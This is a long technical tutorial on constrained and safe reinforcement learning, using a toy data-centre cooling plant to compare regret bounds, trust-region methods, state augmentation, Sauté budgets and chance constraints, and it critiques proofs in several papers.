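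All the growing bounds imply that the average violation per minute shrinks to zero, so the learner meets the limit in the long run, but the total violation can still grow forever. A $\sqrt T$ bound allows 725 excess minutes after one year, about 2,300 after ten and 7,250 after a hundred. With $T^{2/3}$, the ten-year figure is about 30,200. If every excess minute ages the servers, the damage depends on the total and remains even as the average violation falls.

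Yu, Baek and Lee improved on $T^{3/4}$ by limiting the spread of the value estimates. Ghosh and colleagues let the estimated value of a block range over its whole length $H$. But the best policy's values differ between starting states by an amount that doesn't depend on $H$, so the May 2026 algorithm clips its estimates to a fixed spread. The multiplier then becomes the bottleneck. It changes once per block, and its contribution to the bound is

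$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta H T}{2}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Even the best step size leaves a term of order $\sqrt{HT}$, which is $T^{2/3}$ for blocks of $T^{1/3}$ steps. The September algorithm avoids this by adding the violation so far to the state instead of using a changing multiplier. According to Yu, Bae and Lee, it is the first efficient algorithm to achieve $\sqrt T$ for both totals in weakly communicating systems, and apart from logarithms no algorithm can improve on that rate for both at once. Whether an efficient algorithm can do the same in linear systems is still open.

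All the results in the table for weakly communicating systems assume that an optimal stationary policy exists and has the same averages from every state. Chen, Jain and Luo took this for granted, but the two-chiller example shows that the assumption can fail. The efficient algorithms for these systems also require the bias span of the optimal policy as an input, before that policy has been found. The designer also has to fix $T$ beforehand, because the block length depends on it.

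The September algorithm is called "efficient", but it still takes about $S^2AT^{5/2}$ operations. For a plant with 1,000 states and ten actions, one year would require about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, which would take more than 60 years on a machine that does a trillion a second.

Yu, Bae and Lee also tested five methods on a small simulated problem, with ten runs of 32,000 steps each, or about 22 days if each step is one minute, as at the plant. Their algorithm's regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps, and both were lower than those of the May 2026 algorithm. Violation grew linearly for Ghosh and colleagues' primal-dual algorithm and for Chen, Jain and Luo's block method. The block method also earned more reward than the best policy that obeys the limit. A block allowance as loose as the toy plant's would produce both of the block method's results. An algorithm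 with a guarantee that holds as $T$ grows can therefore still violate the limit steadily over the first few weeks.

### Neural-network policies and the trust region

A real plant has dozens of continuous sensor readings, so designers usually represent the policy with a neural network. Trust-region methods improve such a policy in small steps. They estimate the advantage of each action, which is the extra reward from taking it once and then returning to the current policy. The new policy favours actions with a high advantage but must stay close to the old one, because the data come from states that the old policy visited.

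The theory behind these methods guarantees a minimum gain per step. In its discounted form, expressed per minute, the guarantee is

$$\text{gain} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[A] - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $\mathbb{E}[A]$ is the new policy's average advantage in the states that the old policy visits, $\epsilon$ is its largest expected advantage in any single state and $D$ is the average share of action choices that change. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\epsilon$ is 1 and the update changes one choice in a thousand. The penalty is about 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 2 at $\gamma = 0.999$. An average reward between 0 and 1 can't fall by 2, so the second guarantee is empty. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit.

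The discounted bound allows for a changed action affecting every minute that still carries weight, about $1/(1-\gamma)$ minutes. In an ergodic system, the effect of one action fades, so a better bound is possible. Zhang and Ross replaced the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ with $\kappa - 1$, where $\kappa$ is the largest value of Kemeny's constant over all policies. Kemeny's constant is the average number of steps the system needs to reach a state drawn from its long-run distribution, and it is the same from every starting state. For the toy plant, $\kappa - 1$ is about 5.2, so the penalty in the example is only about 0.01.

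Their algorithm, ATRPO (2021), is an average-reward version of trust region policy optimization, a standard method. It clearly outperformed the original on the hardest simulated robots they tried, but it has no constraints. ACPO, which Agnihotri and colleagues published in 2024, added them. Each update solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[\bar A_r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}[\bar A_c] \le d, \quad \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

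Here $\bar A_r$ and $\bar A_c$ are the advantages for reward and cost, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The second condition predicts the new policy's average cost from the old policy's data. The algorithm uses linear and quadratic approximations to make the problem quick to solve. If no small step meets the limit, a recovery step moves the policy towards lower cost and, optionally, lower reward. The option to lower reward assumes that policies with less reward also violate the limit less. This assumption could fail for a cooling controller, which might waste electricity without cooling anything.

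Agnihotri and colleagues also bound how far an update can exceed the limit. Their bound uses a smaller factor than Zhang and Ross's, based on the square root of a mixing measure, but this factor isn't valid in general. Suppose a plant switches between two chillers with probability 0.01 each minute in either direction, and the controller on the first chiller has an extra action that switches at once. Using that action in one minute out of a thousand raises the long-run share of the second chiller from 50% to 52.4%. This rise of 2.4 percentage points exceeds the maximum of 0.35 given by ACPO's inequality but is within Zhang and Ross's maximum of 2.5.

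ACPO's violation guarantee therefore needs the larger factor. With the step size from the experiments, $\delta = 10^{-4}$, and a largest expected cost advantage of 1, one update could then raise the toy plant's average cost to about 0.07 above the limit of 0.01. The error doesn't affect the experimental results, but it means the case for ACPO is mainly empirical.

The test tasks were gathering objects, running in a circle, and controlling traffic in a street grid and at a bottleneck. A simulated ant that gathered objects earned 41.1% more average reward with ACPO than with CPO, the best-known discounted counterpart, while meeting the constraint. For a simpler point-shaped robot, the gain was 52.5%. ACPO violated its limit more in the two traffic tasks, but Agnihotri and colleagues report that it still outperformed the other methods.

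In these tests, the researchers started ten new trajectories every 1,000 training steps and averaged the reward over the next 1,000 steps of each. On the plant, 1,000 steps would take 17 hours, which is too short for the scores to show a slow drift that takes weeks to overheat the servers.

### Actor-critic methods since 2024

Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) proved bounds of order $T^{4/5}$ for a primal-dual method in ergodic systems, or about 37,700 excess minutes in the plant's first year. Their proof covers "general" policies, which include neural networks that meet certain smoothness conditions. Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) analysed a related primal-dual actor-critic method, also for ergodic systems. An actor-critic method trains an actor, which chooses the actions, alongside a critic, which estimates how good they are. In *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs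 with General Parameterization*, Satheesh and Aggarwal (2026) weakened the assumption from ergodic to unichain and proved bounds of order $\sqrt T$.

Yu, Bae and Lee list several differences between this bound and the best result in the table, which it appears to match. The bound holds on average over runs. It also leaves out errors that arise when the networks can't represent the right policy or values exactly, and these can grow linearly with time. An error of 0.001 per minute adds 526 units in the first year, less than the 725 from the $\sqrt T$ term. After ten years it has added 5,256, more than twice as much as the $\sqrt T$ term.

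Violation also has a different meaning in this result. It adds up the long-run average cost that each successive policy would have if it ran forever, rather than the costs the plant actually incurs. A new policy may have a low average cost while the plant is still hot from the previous one, and the sum leaves out the costs incurred because of that leftover heat.

The learned model may also be wrong. The best policy for the toy plant uses the whole 1% allowance, so it leaves no margin for error. If boost mode ends a hot minute with probability 0.49 instead of 0.59, perhaps because of a worn pump, the same policy produces about 6,316 hot minutes a year instead of 5,256. A robust method requires the policy to meet the limit under every model in a given set.

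Robustness complicates primal-dual methods because the worst model for electricity savings may differ from the worst one for heat. Combining reward and cost with a multiplier then no longer gives an ordinary problem with one model and one adjusted reward, so the usual duality argument doesn't apply. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish et al., 2025) presents a method that adjusts the policy directly, without a multiplier.

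The linear program can be used to calculate how much robustness reduces the toy plant's savings. If the chance that boost mode ends a hot minute could be anywhere between 0.49 and 0.59, the controller has to plan for 0.49. It can then use economy mode only 36.5% of the time instead of 49%, which reduces its savings by about a quarter. If the pump turns out to be fine, the plant is hot about 0.83% of the time, and the rest of the allowance goes unused.

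## Making the policy respond to violations so far

The best policy for the toy plant depends only on whether the plant is currently normal or hot, so it takes the same actions after a year of perfect cooling as after a year of constant heat. If a fault pushes the plant over its limit, the policy goes back to an average of 1% hot minutes without making up for the excess.

Chance alone can push the number of hot minutes over the limit. Under this policy, that number has a standard deviation of about 111 over one year and about 350 over ten. A wrong model is worse because its error repeats every year. With the worn pump from the end of the last section, the policy exceeds the limit by about 1,060 minutes a year.

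State augmentation adds a record of past violations to the state, so the policy can choose more careful actions when the plant is over its limit. The result is still a Markov decision process, because the record's next value depends only on its current value and the latest costs. State augmentation with a different record can also limit the probability of ever leaving the safe set.

### One bad week under two controllers

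Suppose a fan fault in week 1 leaves the plant hot for 300 minutes, against a weekly allowance of 100.8, and technicians then fix the fault. One controller uses the fixed policy. The other puts a price on hot minutes, starting at \$70. Each week, it raises the price by 10 cents for each hot minute above the allowance or lowers it by 10 cents for each minute below.

The best policy for the toy plant depends on the price per hot minute. Below \$0.50, the policy always uses economy mode. Between \$0.50 and \$74, it uses economy mode when the plant is normal and boost mode when the plant is hot, which gives an average of 168 hot minutes a week. Above \$74, it always uses boost mode, which gives an average of 34. The table uses these averages after week 1.

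| Week | Fixed policy: hot minutes | Fixed policy: running excess | Price at start of week | Priced policy: hot minutes | Priced policy: running excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 199 | \$70.00 | 300 | 199 |
| 2 | 101 | 199 | \$89.92 | 34 | 132 |
| 3 | 101 | 199 | \$83.25 | 34 | 66 |
| 4 | 101 | 199 | \$76.57 | 34 | −1 |
| 5 | 101 | 199 | \$69.90 | 168 | 66 |
| 6 | 101 | 199 | \$76.62 | 34 | −1 |

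The price-based controller cancels the excess by the end of week 4. It then alternates between careful weeks and hotter ones, with the same long-run average heat and savings as the fixed policy. Because of this alternation, its positive-part violation keeps growing by about 67 minutes every second week.

Recovery reduces the electricity savings. In weeks 2 to 6, the price-based controller saves \$9,912, compared with \$24,696 for the fixed policy. The difference is \$74 for each of the 200 hot minutes avoided, which equals the Lagrange multiplier from the linear program.

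### Keeping the price running after training

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) developed the general version of the price-based controller. The method learns a single policy that takes the state and the price as inputs, and samples many combinations of the two during training. For each price $\lambda$, the policy should maximise the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.

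In operation, learning stops but the price keeps changing. The controller runs the policy for an epoch of $T_0$ steps and then sets

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{epoch } k}(c_t - d)\right)$$

In the trace, $T_0$ is 10,080 minutes and $\eta$ is 1,008, which gives 10 cents per excess minute.

An ordinary primal-dual method also adjusts the Lagrange multiplier, but users typically stop adjusting it when training ends and deploy the final policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show why this can fail with a monitoring task in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Flipping a coin to choose between the two available moves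 is optimal, because the agent then spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

The two requirements could instead be replaced with bonuses for time spent in each region, where a step at the base earns 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the best policy returns to the base every other step, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the bonuses can't be used to choose between policies. The toy plant has a milder version of this problem at \$74, where permanent boost mode ties with a policy that overheats the plant too often.

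When the penalty for violating a requirement changes over time, the agent switches between policies that each break a requirement, but the share of time it spends in each region still meets the requirements on average. In a simulation with epochs of ten steps, the learned policy for one region switched between never staying and always staying, and the agent spent one third of its time there on average.

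Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also ran a primal-dual method on this task. The multiplier passed 1 at about epoch 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about epoch 390,000, because the learner first had to relearn what to do at the new multiplier value. At one step a minute, that delay would last about 55 days. The two simulations aren't directly comparable, because the primal-dual run used much smaller steps for the multiplier, but a policy trained for every multiplier value avoids the relearning.

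### What the long-run guarantee is worth

The main theorem is that, with probability one, the run's long-term average cost is within the limit. The expected average reward is at most $\eta G^2/2$ below the best possible, where $G$ bounds the gap between a single step's cost and the limit.

The theorem assumes that the Slater condition holds, that training has found an optimal policy for every multiplier value, and that each epoch gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. The last assumption does not quite hold for a plant without resets, because each epoch starts wherever the previous one ended. An appendix replaces it with sufficiently long epochs and a technical condition, which slightly weakens the reward guarantee.

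For the controller in the trace, the theorem bounds the loss at \$494 a minute, on a plant that can save at most \$1 a minute. The bound is so loose because it allows for whole weeks of uninterrupted heat. With the weekly totals that occur in the trace, the same proof gives a bound of about 2 cents a minute.

Smaller price steps tighten the bound but let a larger excess build up. The published algorithm starts the price at zero. As long as the price hasn't fallen back to zero, it equals 10 cents per minute of running excess, so it can stay near \$74 only if the plant's total stays about 740 minutes over its limit. At a tenth of a cent per minute, the total would have to stay 74,000 minutes over, or 14 years' allowance. A constant excess has no effect on the long-run average, so neither case contradicts the theorem. Starting the price near its eventual level, as in the trace, avoids most of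 the excess but requires a good estimate of that level.

### Two meanings of "almost surely"

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) describe this result as similar to their own, but doubt whether the algorithm trains a policy that satisfies the constraint almost surely (with probability one). The two groups use "almost surely" for different requirements.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues require the long-run average to meet the limit with probability one. This is the sample-path constraint from earlier, and it allows any finite excess. Sootla and colleagues require the total cost so far to stay within a budget at every step, also with probability one. A plant that is hot for its whole first month and then hot for 1% of the time meets the requirement on the average, but it would exceed an undiscounted budget of 5,256 hot minutes on the fourth day.

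In the monitoring task, the trained policy generally violates a requirement if its Lagrange multipliers are held fixed, and the guarantee applies only while they keep changing. It is also uncertain how well a trained policy approximates the ideal one for every value of the multipliers. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. That test had no reward to maximise, so it doesn't show how much reward the method loses.

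### A budget that must never run out

Sauté, short for "safety augmented", adds the remaining budget to the state. If the discounted budget is $\Delta$, the remaining budget $B_t$ follows

$$B_0 = \Delta, \qquad B_{t+1} = \frac{B_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for the discounting of later costs, which lets the same leftover budget cover more of them. Whenever $B_t$ is negative, an infinite penalty replaces the normal reward. A policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within the budget with probability one, because any chance of overspending would make the expectation infinite. In practice, the learner uses a large finite penalty. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows.

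In an endless run, a discounted budget can support a steady cost of $(1-\gamma)\Delta$ per step. Starting from $B_t = \Delta$, a cost of that size gives

$$B_{t+1} = \frac{\Delta - (1-\gamma)\Delta}{\gamma} = \Delta$$

so the budget is unchanged and the same cost is affordable at the next step, and so on forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta = 1$, the steady cost is 0.01 per minute, the same as the plant's limit.

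However, the average can exceed this rate. If the plant stays cool, the remaining budget grows by about 1% a minute. After 459 minutes it exceeds 100 and grows by more than 1 each minute, so the plant can be hot from then on without exceeding the budget. This is the same burnout problem that discounted costs caused earlier, and requiring the constraint to hold with probability one doesn't remove it. If the plant is instead hot in the first minute, the budget falls to zero and never recovers, so any later hot minute breaks the constraint.

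Random disturbances can also make a budget impossible to guarantee. In the toy plant, a hot minute has at least a 41% chance of leading to another, so a hot spell can last indefinitely. If the plant stays hot forever after a normal first minute, the discounted cost is 99. No policy can therefore guarantee staying within a budget below 99, and every policy meets a budget of 99 or more. Sauté makes sense only for a plant whose controller can stay within the budget under every possible disturbance.

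The experiments avoided these problems by using episodes and setting $\gamma$ to 1 for the budget, so every episode started with a full budget and hot minutes kept their full weight. In one task, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright while limiting its time at certain angles. Over 100 test trajectories per policy, three standard algorithms with the budget added to the state never exceeded it, while versions with a Lagrange multiplier sometimes did. Zero violations in 100 trajectories is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 3% chance of exceeding the budget on each trajectory. On a harder navigation benchmark, a few trajectories did exceed it.

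In a task with a double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues removed the record of the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty. The policy became much worse at the task and left much of the budget unused, because it had to be cautious all the time without knowing how much was left. With the budget in the state, one policy trained with starting budgets between 5 and 100 could also handle several budgets. They add that their method, Sauté, doesn't prevent violations during training.

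### Charging for the running excess

SA-CVI-UCB, the September 2026 algorithm from the last section's table, combines a running record with learning the plant's dynamics. Yu, Bae and Lee add the cumulative violation $z_t$ to the state. It starts at zero and changes by $c_t - d$ each minute, apart from rounding to a fine grid. The reward for each minute becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1})$$

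where $\Phi$ is the Huber potential:

$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0 \\ \Lambda z^2/(2W) & 0 < z \le W \\ \Lambda\,(z - W/2) & z > W \end{cases}$$

The learner pays when the excess grows and gets a refund when it shrinks. The slope of $\Phi$ is the price of one more excess minute. This price is zero while the plant is within its limit, rises to $\Lambda$ at an excess of $W$ minutes, and stays there. $\Lambda$ is two divided by the slack in the Slater condition, and $W$ is $\sqrt T$. For a one-year run of the toy plant, $\Lambda$ is about \$302 and $W$ is about 725. The price passes \$74 at an excess of about 178 minutes, so a planner that knew the toy plant perfectly would let the excess settle around that level.

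When the reshaped rewards are added up over the whole run, each $\Phi(z_t)$ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the last. Since $\Phi(z_1) = 0$, this leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \Phi(z_{T+1})$$

The total penalty therefore depends only on the final excess. If a plant overheats in spring but offsets every minute of overheating by December, its total penalty is zero.

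The reward function on the enlarged state stays fixed, whereas a changing Lagrange multiplier alters the problem from one block to the next. The update of $z$ is known exactly, so the learner only has to estimate the original transition probabilities, and it can pool data from all values of $z$ to do so.

A quadratic potential would also cancel in this way, but its slope would keep rising. The planner has to assign a value to every possible excess, however unlikely. At an excess of 525,600 minutes, a quadratic potential with the same $\Lambda$ and $W$ would charge about \$219,000 for one more minute, compared with \$302 for the Huber potential. Errors in the learned model matter more when the values span a wider range, so charges of that size spoil the regret bound. This is a problem for the proof, and Yu, Bae and Lee don't claim that quadratic penalties perform badly in practice.

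The flatter potential makes the violation bound harder to prove. The analysis first shows that regret plus $\Phi(z_{T+1})$ is at most of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. This alone doesn't limit the final excess, because an overheated plant saves extra money, and the resulting negative regret could offset a large $\Phi(z_{T+1})$. But by strong duality, each excess minute saves at most an extra \$74, apart from random variation, while the potential rises by \$302 for each minute beyond the first 725. The savings therefore can't offset the potential when the excess is very large, so the final excess is also at most of order $\sqrt T$.

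Most of the computation comes from the grid, which covers excesses from $-2T$ to $2T$ in steps of $1/\sqrt T$, or about 1.5 billion values for one year. For each of the $T$ steps, the planner updates every combination of state, action and grid value, and each update sums over all possible next states. This gives the $S^2AT^{5/2}$ operations from the last section. Ignoring constant factors, planning one year for a plant with 10 states and 5 actions takes about $10^{17}$ operations, or 28 hours on a machine that does a trillion a second.

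The 32,000-step simulation from the last section, in which the algorithm's regret and violation grew more slowly than the number of steps, used a chain of eight states with two actions. The system returned to its first state within seven steps whatever the controller did, so it couldn't drift for weeks or break permanently. Yu, Bae and Lee let good stretches offset bad ones when they added up the violation, and they reported any negative total as zero. They also used smaller exploration bonuses than the theorem requires. Multiplying these bonuses by 0.1 or 0.3 didn't change the growth pattern, while every other method had linear regret or violation at some setting.

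### Saved-up surplus and slow recovery

A policy that responds to past violations can also make a plant less safe for a while. After a 120-day winter in which it never runs hot, the plant is 1,728 minutes under its limit. SA-CVI-UCB does not penalize violations until that surplus is used up, so the controller could save electricity by letting the plant run hot for 29 hours in a row.

A moving multiplier limits how much surplus can accumulate, because the price can't fall below zero. At 10 cents per minute, the price falls from \$74 to zero after 740 minutes of surplus, and any further surplus is lost. But the price changes only once per epoch. If the best policy at a price of zero is to switch the chillers off, the plant could be hot for a week before the price rises. Shorter epochs reduce this delay but give noisier estimates of the average cost.

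The designer could also set a minimum for the running excess in SA-CVI-UCB, so that unused allowance expires there too. The published proof doesn't cover that change. A separate limit on the length of each hot spell would address the danger more directly.

Recovery can be slow even when the controller responds at once. In the toy plant, permanent boost mode reduces the excess by only 67 minutes a week, so offsetting an excess of 2,000 minutes would take 30 weeks and cost about \$148,000 in lost savings. If even the safest policy only just met the limit, the plant could never offset the excess.

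Once the remaining Sauté budget is negative, dividing it by $\gamma$ can't make it positive again. The learner then receives the same penalty at every later step whatever it does, so it has no reason to cool the plant. In an episodic task the next reset ends this, but in a continuing task the plant could stay hot forever.

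## Training under a limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe set

A limit on average cost or a budget still allows some hot minutes. If leaving the safe set even once is a disaster, the owner needs a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that the plant ever leaves. That probability is hard to learn from directly because each run gives only one yes-or-no outcome. Mestres and colleagues found that constraining it directly tended to stall learning on their robots, possibly because the signal is so sparse.

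Two published methods avoid this problem. One replaces the probability with a discounted count of safe minutes and learns from a single run without a model. The other keeps the probability exact by adding flags to the state, but needs a model of the plant.

### Counting safe minutes

In *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues replace the joint constraint with

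$$U_{s_0}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}})\right] \ge c$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 in a safe minute and 0 in an unsafe one. A plant that is always safe scores $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the learner trains on its ordinary reward plus a bonus of $\lambda$ for each safe minute.

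The limit $c$ has to be very close to 100 for this to say anything about the joint constraint. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the plant is unsafe at minute $t$, and suppose that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t p_t \le \gamma^T \delta$$

1. Dropping all the minutes after $T$ can only make the left side smaller, so the inequality still holds for the rest.
2. Each remaining weight $\gamma^t$ is at least $\gamma^T$. Dividing by $\gamma^T$ therefore gives $p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_T \le \delta$.
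3. The probability of leaving the safe set by minute $T$ is at most this sum (the union bound), so it is at most $\delta$.

In terms of safe minutes, the condition is

$$c = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\delta$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $T = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 99.9963, which leaves an allowance of 0.0037 discounted hot minutes.

Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper gives a looser limit of 99.004 for the same numbers, which allows 0.996 discounted hot minutes, 272 times the correct amount. A plant that is certain to be hot at minute 1, and is never hot at any other time, has 0.99 discounted hot minutes. It therefore meets this limit although it has no chance of staying safe for 100 minutes. The formula appears to be a slip in adapting an earlier theorem. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) starts from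 a normalised level of $1-\delta$ and adds a slack of $\delta[1-\gamma^T(1-\gamma)]$, which gives the limit derived above. The 2021 version subtracts the same slack from 1.

### A short guarantee from a long assumption

To ensure that the limit can be met, both papers assume that a policy exists whose probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most $\gamma^T(1-\gamma)\delta$. For the numbers above, this is about 3.7 in 100,000, so the designer has to assume that some policy has a 99.996% chance of staying safe forever to get a guarantee of a 99% chance of staying safe for 100 minutes.

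The theorem's assumption is stronger than the limit requires, because it rules out plants that no policy can keep safe forever. Suppose a plant overheats for single minutes at random, with a probability of 3.66 in 100,000 each minute. It just meets the limit, and its probability of overheating by minute 100 is about 0.4%. But it overheats for an average of 19 minutes a year and is certain to overheat eventually. The method can therefore work on some plants that the assumption rules out.

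Guarantees over longer horizons need a larger $\gamma$. For a horizon $T$, the assumption is weakest at $\gamma = T/(T+1)$. The table shows the limit that at least one policy's lifetime risk must stay below when $\delta = 0.01$.

| Horizon of the guarantee | With $\gamma = 0.99$ | With the best $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 3.7 in 100,000 | 3.7 in 100,000 |
| One day | 5 in 100 billion | 2.6 in a million |
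| One week | $10^{-48}$ | 3.6 in 10 million |
| One year | $10^{-2298}$ | 7 in a billion |

The best $\gamma$ for a one-year horizon is about 0.999998, but learning algorithms tend to fail at much shorter horizons. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a plant that is safe for 17 hours and then hot forever still satisfies the correct limit for 100 minutes.

Mestres and colleagues calculate how much the guarantee weakens if a designer sets the limit for an undiscounted sum but trains with discounting. For a run of 100 minutes at $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the risk rises from 1% to 1.7%. For 1,000 minutes, the bound is 23, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. They still used a $\gamma$ below 1 in their experiments because it worked better in practice, but their robots trained in ten-second episodes.

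### Updating from wherever the plant is

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' algorithm is a primal-dual method with the resets taken out.

1. Choose a starting policy, a starting multiplier and two step sizes.
2. Run the plant for a random time, with a 1% chance of stopping each minute if $\gamma = 0.99$. Call the state it has reached $s_k$.
3. Run it for a second random time, drawn in the same way, and add up the rewards and the safe minutes. From these, estimate the policy gradient and $U_{s_k}$.
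4. Move the policy a small step along the estimated gradient.
5. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(\hat U_{s_k} - c))$, where $\hat U_{s_k}$ is the estimate. Too few safe minutes raise the bonus.
6. Go back to step 2 without moving the plant.

Each update takes about 200 minutes on average, so the cooling plant would get about 2,600 updates a year. Paternain and colleagues used 40,000 updates to train a simulated agent, with resets, to cross a square map with five obstacles and avoid each one with 99.9% probability. That many updates would take the plant 15 years. On average, the agent reached the required safety after about 10,000 updates.

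The multipliers in that experiment ended at values from 1.128 for the easiest obstacle to 2.835 for the hardest. When the researchers retrained the agent with a fixed bonus of 1.128 for every obstacle, the agent was not safe enough. A fixed bonus of 2.835 made it safe but reduced its reward. So adjusting the multipliers automatically was useful, at least when resets were available.

Step 5 is also noisy in practice. If the plant is safe throughout, $\hat U_{s_k}$ is the length of the second run, which has a mean of about 100 minutes and a standard deviation of about 100. A safe run that stops after 30 minutes therefore looks like a shortfall of 70 safe minutes, although the allowance is only 0.0037 minutes. Counting hot minutes instead would remove this noise, because every safe run would give zero. But a single hot minute would still count as much as 273 allowances, so the multiplier would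 rise in rare jumps and drift down slowly in between.

### Does a gradient from the wrong state help?

The algorithm estimates gradients for $s_k$, but the objective is defined for the original state $s_0$. Theorem 1 in the 2021 paper gives conditions under which the gradient for $s_k$ still points in a useful direction. Both gradients are weighted averages of the same contributions from individual states, and they differ only in the weights, which are the discounted occupancy measures from the two starting states.

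Let $g_0$ and $g_k$ be the gradients for $s_0$ and $s_k$, let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two occupancy measures, and let $\|D\|$ bound the size of any state's contribution. Changing the weights can change the average by at most $2\|D\|\Delta$. The theorem follows from splitting $g_k$ into $g_0$ and the difference:

$$\langle g_0, g_k\rangle \;\ge\; \|g_0\|\,\bigl(\|g_0\| - 2\|D\|\Delta\bigr)$$

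If the right side is positive, the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, so a small enough step along $g_k$ also improves the objective for $s_0$.

For the toy plant in economy mode, $\Delta$ between a normal and a hot start is 0.048 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The theorem therefore applies while $g_0$ is longer than about a tenth of $\|D\|$. This may well be true early in training. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as the policy approaches an optimum, while $\Delta$ doesn't, so the theorem stops applying before learning is finished. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues acknowledge that the occupancy measures have to be closer near an optimum.

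$\Delta$ is 1 for the two chillers when the policy never turns the valve. The right side then can't be positive, because $g_0$ is an average of contributions no larger than $\|D\|$. An update measured on one chiller may not improve the other, or may make it worse.

The earlier paper *Policy Gradient for Continuing Tasks in Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Paternain, Bazerque and Ribeiro, 2020) avoided the condition on occupancy measures by restricting the form of the policy. Its agent also learned to navigate a repeating route without resets, but the problem had only a reward and no safety constraint, so there was no constraint to estimate from the wrong state.

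### The multiplier needs a sign

The second half of Theorem 1 is meant to show that the multiplier also moves in a useful direction. It gives a lower bound on the product $U_{s_0}U_{s_k}$. Both factors count safe minutes, so their product is never negative, whatever the plant does. The update in step 5 depends on the sign of $U_{s_k} - c$, which the theorem doesn't cover.

In the earlier toy plant example, with a limit of 6 discounted hot minutes, the product is positive, but a measurement from a normal minute lowers the multiplier and one from a hot minute raises it.

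The same occupancy measures give a more useful condition, because they show that the two values of $U$ can differ by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The sign is therefore right whenever $U_{s_0}$ is further than that from $c$. In the toy plant the difference is 4.8 minutes, but with the strict limit of 99.9963, even a perfect policy's $U$ is only 0.0037 above $c$. An update that starts in a hot minute will therefore raise the multiplier even if the policy never causes another hot minute.

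A larger $\gamma$ can't fix this for the toy plant. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the difference approaches five minutes, while the slack can't exceed $\delta = 0.01$. The errors may partly cancel over many updates, but Theorem 1 doesn't prove that they do.

### How slowly the starting state may fade

The distance $\Delta$ is small if the plant forgets its starting state quickly compared with the discount horizon. Proposition 2 in the same paper connects it to the mixing time $\tau$. It states that, for $\epsilon$ above 1/4,

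$$\gamma \ge \left(\frac{4(1-\epsilon)}{3}\right)^{1/\tau} \quad\text{ensures}\quad \Delta \le \epsilon$$

The proof first bounds the distance between each occupancy measure and the long-run distribution, using the largest possible distance, 1, for the first $\tau$ steps and 1/4 afterwards. The total is $1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\gamma^\tau$, which is at most $\epsilon$ under the condition on $\gamma$. The bound stated in the proof is $\epsilon/2$, and the proof needs that smaller value because it adds the distances for two starting states. Without the missing factor of two, the argument gives only $\Delta \le 2\epsilon$. In the paper's example, with $\tau = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this bound is 1, which always holds because no distance can be larger.

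A standard fact about mixing repairs most of this. If every starting state is within 1/4 of the long-run distribution after $\tau$ steps, any two starting states are within 1/2 of each other. That distance at least halves again with every further $\tau$ steps. With $x = \gamma^\tau$, the block of steps from $j\tau$ to $(j+1)\tau$ has a total discounted weight of $x^j(1-x)$, so

$$\Delta \le \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} x^j(1-x)\,2^{-j} = \frac{1-x}{1-x/2}$$

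For $\tau = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.992$, $x$ is about 2/3 and the bound is 0.5, as in the paper's example. With $\gamma$ at exactly 0.99, the bound is 0.57. This argument proves the proposition as printed for $\epsilon$ between 1/4 and 1/2, and it also covers values below 1/4. It does not prove the proposition for values above 1/2.

Suppose the cooling plant has a large tank and a mixing time of six hours. Reducing $\Delta$ to 0.1 then requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.99985, which makes each random run last 4.6 days on average. With two runs per update, the algorithm makes about 39 updates a year. A smaller $\gamma$ makes updates more frequent but their directions less reliable, and shortens the horizon of the safety guarantee.

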